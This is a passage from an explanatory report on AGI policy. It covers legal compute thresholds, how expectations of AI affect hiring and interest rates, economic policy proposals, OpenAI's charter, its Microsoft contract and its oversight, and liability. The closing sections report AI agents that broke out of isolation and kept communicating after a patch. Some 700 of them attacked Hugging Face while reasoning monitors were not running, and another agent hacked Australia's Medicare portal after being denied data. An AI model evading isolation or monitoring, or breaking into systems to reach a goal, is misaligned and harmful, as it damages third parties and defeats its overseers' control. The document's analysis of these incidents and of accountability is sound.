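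California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which had the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish's figures suggest that the objection in the veto was correct. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the Hugging Face attack, the most important AI incident of the year so far, took place, and the law did not cover it.

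The procedures in these laws have aged better than the numerical thresholds. A duty to publish a safety framework also covers dangers the company finds later, and an official who receives incident reports can learn from incidents the drafters did not foresee. Thresholds stay useful longer if someone can update them quickly. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation, but only the legislature can change California's definitions, though a state department will recommend updates every year from January 2027.

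Having no rule also caused problems. In June, the federal government wanted to restrict a model it considered dangerous, but it had no public threshold, no finished test and no law written for the purpose. As a result, Anthropic's customers lost access for almost three weeks. A modest law passed a year earlier could have settled who would test the model, what result would justify a restriction and how the company could appeal, even if its threshold had been wrong.

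So far, legislators have mostly required disclosure, which is a mild measure by Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary intervention. It is reasonable to pass disclosure rules on weaker evidence than bans, because a mistaken disclosure rule wastes some staff time, while a mistaken ban could keep a useful medical model off the market. But if a company discovers a dangerous capability and reports it properly, SB 53 gives California no power to stop the release.

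The largest gap in these rules may be the period before a model is released. Self-improvement would begin inside a laboratory, with models the public has never used. California has one of the few rules that apply at this stage, requiring developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but it covers only large developers and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that used a more efficient model to automate its research could stay below that threshold.

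## How does the expectation of AGI affect jobs and economic policy now?

Employers can act on a forecast much faster than legislators can. A company that expects AI to do its bookkeeping in two years can stop hiring bookkeepers today, so someone misses out on a job before AI has done any of the work.

This is an anticipatory effect, meaning that people change their behaviour because they expect AGI, not because of what present systems do. But few employers mention AGI by name. Most of the evidence concerns what executives expect from AI over the next year or two, so it shows how firms respond to forecasts of better AI in general.

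### Three causes that look alike

When a company cuts jobs and mentions AI, the AI may already be doing the work, or managers may expect it to do so soon. They may also be cutting for some other reason, such as slow sales, and blaming AI because that sounds better to investors. Journalists call this last practice "AI washing". The announcement usually reads the same in all three cases, but other evidence could tell them apart:

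| Cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| AI does the work | Cuts come after the firm installs the AI, and the remaining staff produce as much as before |
| The firm expects AI to do the work | Cuts come before the AI is in use, and the firm hires again if the AI disappoints |
| The firm blames AI for other cuts | Similar firms that make no use of AI cut just as much |

Outsiders rarely have evidence of whether a company cut jobs because it expected advanced AI. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon was laying off 14,000 middle managers as it prepared for advanced AI with a "leaner" workforce. The following February, Fortune (2026) also cited 14,000 layoffs at Amazon, but attributed them to trimming corporate bloat. Both explanations could be partly true, since executives who already want fewer staff will find it easier to cut jobs if AI might do some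 of the work.

### What executives report

Executives say they are cutting jobs early. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey suggesting that companies are reducing headcount because of what AI might soon be able to do.

A Duke University survey of 750 chief financial officers, released in March 2026, found that 44% of the companies planned AI-related job cuts that year, according to Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026). The cuts would eliminate about 502,000 jobs, compared with only 55,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure is for planned cuts and the 2025 figure is for actual layoffs. Even if all 502,000 were white-collar jobs, they would be only about 1.6% of US white-collar employment.

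The same finance chiefs had seen little benefit from AI so far. John Graham, who directs the survey, said that the productivity they saw was "more of a wish than a realized fact". Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers compared this to the early computer age, when the economist Robert Solow said that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers did eventually raise productivity, and firms that expect the same of AI may be right, but those that cut staff before the gains arrive are acting on a forecast.

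Other surveys show that expectations are ahead of results. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* describes a survey of nearly 12,000 executives, personnel managers, investors and employees by the consultancy Mercer. Among the chief executives, 99% expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years, but only 32% of executives thought their organisations were good at combining people with AI. The 99% would include a chief executive who expected a firm of 10,000 people to lose five jobs.

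The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and that the reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. If AI had already taken over the work of the employees who were cut, those companies should be doing better than the rest. The result is easier to explain if companies cut jobs because they expected AI to take over the work later, or blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons ("AI washing"), although returns may take longer to appear.

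Cutting jobs early may even delay the productivity gains expected from AI. A researcher writing in Fortune in August 2026 had studied millions of job satisfaction reviews with colleagues, along with company accounts and layoff announcements. They found that layoffs that companies attribute to AI worsen employees' feelings about it, and those feelings are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm becomes more productive with AI.

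Executives answering any of these surveys can give researchers the same flattering explanation their companies gave investors. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs instead asked its own bankers about their clients. Fortune reported that only 11% of the companies were linking layoffs to AI, though 31% of those in technology, media and communications were. Nearly half of the bankers said clients were using AI mainly to increase productivity and revenue, and only a fifth said clients were using it mainly to cut costs. Bankers have less reason than executives to exaggerate, but they don't know as much about why a client laid people off.

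### Missing jobs

A firm that expects AI to improve can leave posts empty instead of firing anyone. Junior posts are the obvious ones to leave empty because new staff take time to become useful.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm $30,000 more than they bring in during the first year, then brings in $20,000 more than they cost in each of the next two. Hiring the trainee gains the firm $10,000. If managers think there is a 40% chance that AI will take over the job after the first year, the expected gain from the later years falls from $40,000 to $24,000, and the firm can expect to lose $6,000 by hiring. Any probability above 25% produces an expected loss. An experienced worker who brings in more than they cost from the first month would still be worth hiring. So expecting AI to do a job can hurt young people most, even if AI can do none of it today.

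The best-known estimate of jobs lost in this way comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the two organisations' November report. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are missing. About 700,000 of these reflect a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have created if the trend had continued.

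"The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote. "They're not being hired in the first place." They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. In an industry where entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, for example, that would mean a share of between 18.4% and 19.4%.

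The fall in postings is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure. Anything that slowed white-collar hiring could have produced the 1.5 million gap, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The difference between industries is harder to explain without AI, though technology companies, which use AI heavily, also hired unusually many people in 2021. Neither figure shows whether employers stopped hiring because AI was doing the junior work or because they thought it soon would.

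Studies of entry-level employment also have difficulty separating the effects of using AI from the effects of expecting it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. But "exposed" means that AI could in principle do many of the tasks, and an employer can know this without using any AI. The fall also began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when language models could do far less than they can now.

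### Studies that find small effects

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) examined the effects of actual chatbot use. It matched survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at about 7,000 workplaces, to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% as of 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks.

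The Danish and American results may both be right. Comparing workplaces that use chatbots with those that don't can detect the effects of AI doing the work. It could easily miss the effects of expecting AI to do it, because a manager who has never bought a chatbot can still put off hiring an accountant after reading that AI will soon replace accountants. If the expectation spreads to every firm at once, there are no unaffected firms left to compare.

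Economy-wide data show little disruption so far. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, considers the idea that AI is disrupting the job market "largely speculative", Fortune reported in February 2026. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what AI agents can do, and expects AI to affect wages before employment. If that is right, a government that watches only the unemployment rate will notice the effects late.

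Overall, the evidence suggests that expectations about AI have modestly slowed hiring, mainly of young people for white-collar jobs. Executives say they are acting on these expectations, and slower hiring is consistent with this. But no study has yet separated the effect of expectations from the effects of higher interest rates and the work that AI already does.

### Career choices

Workers also have to forecast. A doctorate in mathematics can take five years or more, and temporary research posts often follow, so a student who starts in 2026 is relying on a guess about what universities will want in the mid-2030s.

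The expectation of AGI can lead people to leave a profession before AI has taken any jobs in it. Suppose 100 doctoral students plan academic careers in mathematics, and AI's recent results persuade 20 of them to leave for other work. If AI later replaces mathematicians, those 20 will have chosen well. If it doesn't, universities will be short of mathematicians, and higher salaries will not produce replacements quickly because training takes a decade.

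These career choices are hard to measure. A survey can ask students whether they still expect an academic career, but those who say they might leave may stay, and people who are upset about AI may be more likely to answer. Enrolment and resignation records would be better evidence, though they come later and rarely show why someone left.

### What interest rates reveal

Investors may also be acting on their beliefs about AI, and bond prices are one way to infer those beliefs. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to die before then. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

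The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues chose 30% because they define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point to r.

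Real rates in 2026 are far below 31%. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds stayed between 2.43% and 2.78% from January to May, according to *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. The ten-year rate was 2.36% in mid-July, up from 2.06% a year earlier, and YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* puts its long-term average at 0.99%. Basil Halperin said in a March podcast interview that the 30-year rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He concluded that markets do not expect explosive growth soon "with any strong degree of confidence".

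The words "strong degree of confidence" are important, because a bond price is an average over possible futures, and the futures in which people are rich count for very little in it. Suppose growth will be 1% a year, except that there is some chance it will jump to 30% after 20 years. With the same values of ρ and σ, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
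|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A one in five chance of explosive economic growth would raise interest rates by only 0.7 percentage points, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy can easily hide a change that small. Interest rates in 2026 are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but poor evidence against a probability of 10 to 20%, which is about the level at which early preparation starts to be justified. They are even weaker evidence about AGI, because it could arrive without producing 30% growth. Halperin says that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

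The equation may also fail. Chow and colleagues concede that uncertainty can lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In their formula, the interest rate falls by the variance of growth divided by 2σ². If expected growth rose to 5% but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would be 4% instead of 6%. They also accept that people might not save less if growth brought new goods that they badly wanted to buy later. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not one thing.

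A more serious objection is that AI may not enrich everyone. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. In models of this kind, households that own shares in the new economy do well, while others expect to consume less and want safe savings, as a worker who fears losing a salary to AI might buy bonds even when the economy is growing fast.

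Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher. But none of those forecasts involved machines replacing most workers, so the relationship might not hold if AGI does that.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved when new AI models came out. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

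Under the Ramsey argument, good news about AI should have the opposite effect. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also consider explanations in which growth is still expected to rise. For instance, wealthy people who profit from AI may save more of their income, or investors may think AI will improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

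Their data are not enough to show which of these explanations is right. Thirty dates is a small sample, and other news arrived in the same weeks, though the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases. If the result holds up, investors take AI seriously enough to change what they pay for government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Economists disagree about whether such expectations should raise or lower interest rates, so nobody can yet use bond yields to estimate when AGI will arrive.

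Share prices are even harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them. But they can react to stories. In February 2026 Citrini, an investment research firm, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. The stock market fell at about the same time the essay came out, and some people blamed the essay.

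### Can economic policy wait?

If AI displaces workers slowly, governments can wait to see who needs help, as Sarma and colleagues advise. Waiting helps because nobody yet knows which occupations will shrink. For example, a government that began retraining workers in 2022 to prepare them for AI might well have taught them to write software, which may be one of the occupations AI shrinks.

Many tools for helping workers take years to build. When Covid-19 closed workplaces in 2020, the US Congress wanted to replace lost wages, but many states' unemployment systems were too old to calculate a share of each person's previous pay. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, and many people received more than they had earned at work. Tax systems change slowly too. A country that gets most of its revenue from wages cannot switch to taxing profits or consumption in the year that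 wages fall. Portable benefits, such as health insurance that stays with a worker between jobs, need new laws and new agreements with insurers.

Jobs might also disappear more suddenly than the technology spreads. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of the jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of a recession. Firms put off reorganising while business is good and do it all at once when sales fall. If AI could replace 100 of a company's clerks, the company might lose ten of them over several good years and the other 90 within months of a downturn, when tax revenue is falling and other employers have stopped hiring. Slow adoption would then give much less warning of job losses than it seems to.

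Governments can prepare for job losses without paying compensation for jobs that still exist. The systems that deliver payments are fairly cheap but slow to build, whereas the payments themselves are expensive but quick to start. A state could therefore spend two years replacing its unemployment computers and decide on the size of benefits only when people start losing work. Anthropic suggests a similar sequence in a proposal for the United States, with tiers of policies for increasing levels of disruption. Each tier is meant to allow time to judge whether the next one is necessary. Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells the technology that would cause the disruption. It also argues that any measure that slows firms down must apply to all of them, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

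### What kind of help

Economists disagree about how governments should prepare for job losses from AI. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments, as Irwin and Brown report. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In slides hosted by the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek argues that taxes and spending suit this problem better than interest rates do. A central bank cannot cut rates only for the industries where AI has put people out of work.

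*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate so much that even they end up worse off. Suppose there are ten firms, and each can save 3 by replacing a worker. Each worker's spending brings the ten firms a total profit of 4, shared equally. A firm that replaces its worker saves 3 and loses only 0.4 of that profit, so it has reason to do so. But if all ten do this, each saves 3 and loses 4. Of the measures compared, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem in the model. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm help somewhat. A universal basic income supports the people who lose out but does not change firms' choices.

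The weak point of the trap is its assumption that owners spend much less of each extra dollar than workers do, and that nothing else makes up the difference. If the owners of the ten firms spend or invest what they save on wages, total demand need not fall. Halperin made this objection when discussing the Citrini essay, which has a similar plot, arguing that income has to go somewhere and someone has to buy what the economy produces. A tax on automation would also require officials to define automation and decide whether it includes tools such as spreadsheets.

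### Google DeepMind's 24 interventions

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, offers the broadest comparison of policies. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, using an automated evaluation with multiple software agents. The futures it considers range from mild disruption, in which people take a while to find new jobs, to a theoretical limit at which human labour is no longer needed. The paper recommends a phased strategy of "least regret", meaning one that should turn out reasonably well in any of these futures. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

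Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a certain amount receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. Suppose the threshold is $40,000 and the rate is 50%, so that the payment is half the difference between a person's earnings and $40,000. Someone with no income receives $20,000. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000, for a total of $30,000. The payment stops at $40,000.

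This is especially attractive when nobody can tell why jobs are disappearing. An accountant whose income drops from $60,000 to $20,000 would get the $10,000 whether the cause was AI, an employer's expectations of AI or an ordinary recession. Spending would also adjust automatically. If a million people who had earned more than the threshold lost all their income, the programme would cost an extra $20 billion a year. If AI displaced nobody, the government would pay only the people who were already below the threshold.

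The scheme still has drawbacks. People below the threshold keep only 50 cents of each additional dollar they earn, which gives them less reason to work. Tax authorities usually learn about a person's income after the end of the year, too late for someone who lost their job in March. If most people stopped earning, there would be few wages left to tax, and the money would have to come from profits, consumption or the owners of AI.

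Automated agents can compare many policies across many futures quickly and by the same criteria, but they have no data from an economy without human labour, because no such economy has existed. If the agents share a mistaken assumption, adding more of them will not correct it. The result is therefore better treated as an organised set of arguments for the negative income tax than as a measurement of its effects.

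Google DeepMind also has an interest in which policy a government chooses. A negative income tax leaves firms as free as before to buy automation, whereas the tax recommended in *The AI Layoff Trap* would make automation more expensive. That interest doesn't make the company's recommendation of a negative income tax wrong, and the idea is decades older than the company. But a government should want an assessment from someone who doesn't sell AI before choosing between the two.

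In *Economic Policy for AGI*, a companion essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) narrows the list to 11 policies. Jacobs and Imas, who both work at Google DeepMind, judge each policy on its effect on people's welfare and resilience, the control it gives citizens, how well it lasts across different futures, and its feasibility. Feasibility matters a great deal for a measure that has to be ready in time, because a scheme that scores well in every future but takes Congress fifteen years to pass would not help a worker who loses their job in 2030.

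### Bills on reporting AI-related job losses

Better data on how AI affects jobs would help both those who want to wait and those who want to act early. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill because of it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

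The question about unfilled posts is the most valuable part because layoff figures would miss nearly all of the change that the Burning Glass Institute describes. But honest answers may be hard to get. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason, and none did so in the first months. A company may want investors to think AI is making it efficient, but it has little to gain from telling a labour department that AI put people out of work.

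Even if employers answered honestly, a count of jobs cut because of AI would mix jobs that AI had taken over with jobs that managers expected it to take over. The government could separate the two by also asking employers which AI system now does the work and when it started. An employer that could not name a system would have cut the job because it expected AI to take over the work, or for some other reason.

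## Who answers for promises about AGI and for harm done on the way to it?

AI companies also act on the expectation of AGI. They have promised to behave in certain ways when it comes, and they are building towards it with systems that can already do damage. Anyone who wants to enforce these promises has to show that AGI has arrived or is close, which is hard if the promises don't define AGI precisely enough to test. However AGI is defined, someone whose computers are hacked by an AI agent has to find out whose agent it was and whether the law makes that company pay.

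### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the charter's unusual pledge that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

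The charter does not specify whose estimate counts, so the trigger is harder to test than the number makes it look. If OpenAI's directors had shared Dario Amodei's expectation of some form of AGI in 2026, and thought Anthropic careful enough, the charter would have committed them to stop competing with one of their main rivals. They could also have cited the 2023 survey of researchers, which gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, and kept competing. OpenAI also judges which rivals are safety-conscious, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken the pledge.

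OpenAI has since changed how it describes its aims. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. The new principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026), but they do promise openness about future changes. Openness is worth having, but a promise gives others little protection if the company can rewrite it alone.

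### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft had more power to hold OpenAI to its word, because it had a contract. For years the contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019 to its end:

| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
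|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's definition | OpenAI meant to license only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, when OpenAI's systems could earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of revenue |
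| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

Profit is a poor sign of AGI, although accountants can measure it. Software that only wrote code could pass the profit test if enough firms bought it, and competitors selling something just as good could drive down the price of a real AGI until it failed.

The expert panel addressed a conflict of interest. Suppose OpenAI was paying Microsoft a $5 billion share of its revenue each year. OpenAI would save $10 billion by declaring AGI two years early, and Microsoft would have just as much reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Independent experts would have no such stake, but they would still need criteria, and the companies did not publish the contractual definition. The companies also made the panel's verdict matter less. According to Microsoft (2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI.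 Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can offer all its services through any cloud provider, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

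Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus tried several versions of an AGI threshold and then replaced it with dates. Dates work well for dividing money, but a promise about safety needs a capability trigger, because how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on the date.

### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return:

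- When the corporation's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the corporation's control or mission.
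- The corporation must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The memorandum mentions AGI several times without defining it. The missing definition does little harm, because none of these duties begins when AGI arrives. For example, a judge can determine whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice without having a view about machine intelligence.

The charter's promise to step aside is less clearly binding. OpenAI has to "publish" the charter, which the memorandum describes as containing the principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, takes this to mean that OpenAI must adopt those principles, including the promise. That is the more natural reading, but OpenAI could reply that it agreed only to publish them. The campaign wants OpenAI to settle the matter in its first annual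 report.

Outsiders can see little of how the oversight works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. This is good evidence that the committee has some power. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also a director of the company it oversees, although OpenAI had a year to appoint another.

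### Musk's lawsuit

Kolter gave this testimony in a case brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose by becoming a for-profit company. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept its promises.

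The three-year time limit for suing suits a dispute over a late delivery better than one over a promise about a technology that may take decades. If a company moves away from its mission in small steps, a donor may not know which step to sue over, and by the time the change is obvious, the first steps may be too old to challenge.

Public enforcement is better suited to promises of this kind because an attorney general can supervise a charity continuously, but it depends on what the official in office wants. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits. He accepted conditions instead.

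### Promising less once the law can enforce it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, avoids the problem of defining AGI by basing decisions on a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber-security and AI research. If a model reached the "critical" level in any of these areas, OpenAI would stop developing it.

However, the framework left the safeguards for critical models to a future update. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI designated its then-unreleased Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before writing that update. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and in August promised a revised framework. The threshold worked in that OpenAI noticed crossing it, but the company had not yet written down what should happen next.

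In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and Europe's code of practice. Under SB 53, the state can fine OpenAI for breaking this one. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. The new document omits the promise to stop development, mostly covers models used outside the company, and makes outside testing something OpenAI "may" seek.

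This is predictable when a law penalises companies for breaking commitments they write themselves, because it gives them a reason to commit to less. The remedy is for legislators to set minimum content, for example by requiring every framework to cover models in internal testing. Auditors of the kind the companies promised in the White House accord could check whether a firm follows its framework, but could not add what it leaves out.

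### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some critics say that talk of AGI diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Two incidents in 2026 were examples of such harm. The first was the July attack on Hugging Face, which began with failures inside OpenAI two months earlier.

According to the account that Not For Private Gain assembled largely from OpenAI's disclosures, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board from May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber-security evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its evaluations on July 7. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking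 more than 17,000 separate actions. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also accessed five customer datasets.

Several people at OpenAI therefore knew part of the story before the attack. It is not public whether the nonprofit's safety committee knew any of it. Nobody at the company seems to have known about the attack while it was happening, because OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and gone to the police.

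A duty to report attacks would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The law lacked a duty to report containment failures inside the laboratory before anyone outside was harmed. California's rule covers losses of control only if they injure someone. A rule without that condition could have applied on June 27, or at the latest on July 4, when a regulator might have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

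### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls, over hacking by AI agents. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

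California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither was written for AI, so the state did not have to wait for a new statute or a definition of AGI.

The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If a court somehow counted all 17,000 actions in the attack, it would be $85 million. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The most useful remedy would probably be a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, because it would apply to future experiments.

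OpenAI answers that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Models from Anthropic and Meta have indeed entered other organisations' systems. Their incidents are a fair argument for a rule that covers all developers, but a weak defence of restarting the tests on July 7.

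No court has yet examined the allegations. The 80 incidents may range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face, but the public cannot tell, which is part of California's complaint. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The Medicare portal

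On June 19, 2026, an internal agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for public tips. Agency staff did not see the message until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said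 OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. For at least another 29, it knew and did not tell the Australians. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours, like New York's, the email would have gone out by August 15, but only monitoring agents while they work could have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out what had happened.

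Ordinary data breach laws fit this case badly. They usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and they protect personal information. The Australian agency could not report a break-in it had not noticed, and the AI agent apparently took no personal information. Australia needed a rule that the company running an agent must promptly tell whoever the agent has harmed, and a government contact point that is monitored at night. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

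The hack also left little for anyone to pay for. The agency could add up the hours its staff spent investigating, but the total would be a poor measure of how serious it is when an unsupervised agent hacks a government.

### Negligence and strict liability

A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. This standard is sensible because it rewards precautions. The strongest objection is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI agents, and the company holds most of the evidence. OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount in the Hugging Face case. Without the entries for June 27 and July 4, a claimant would have found it far harder to show that the company should have stopped.

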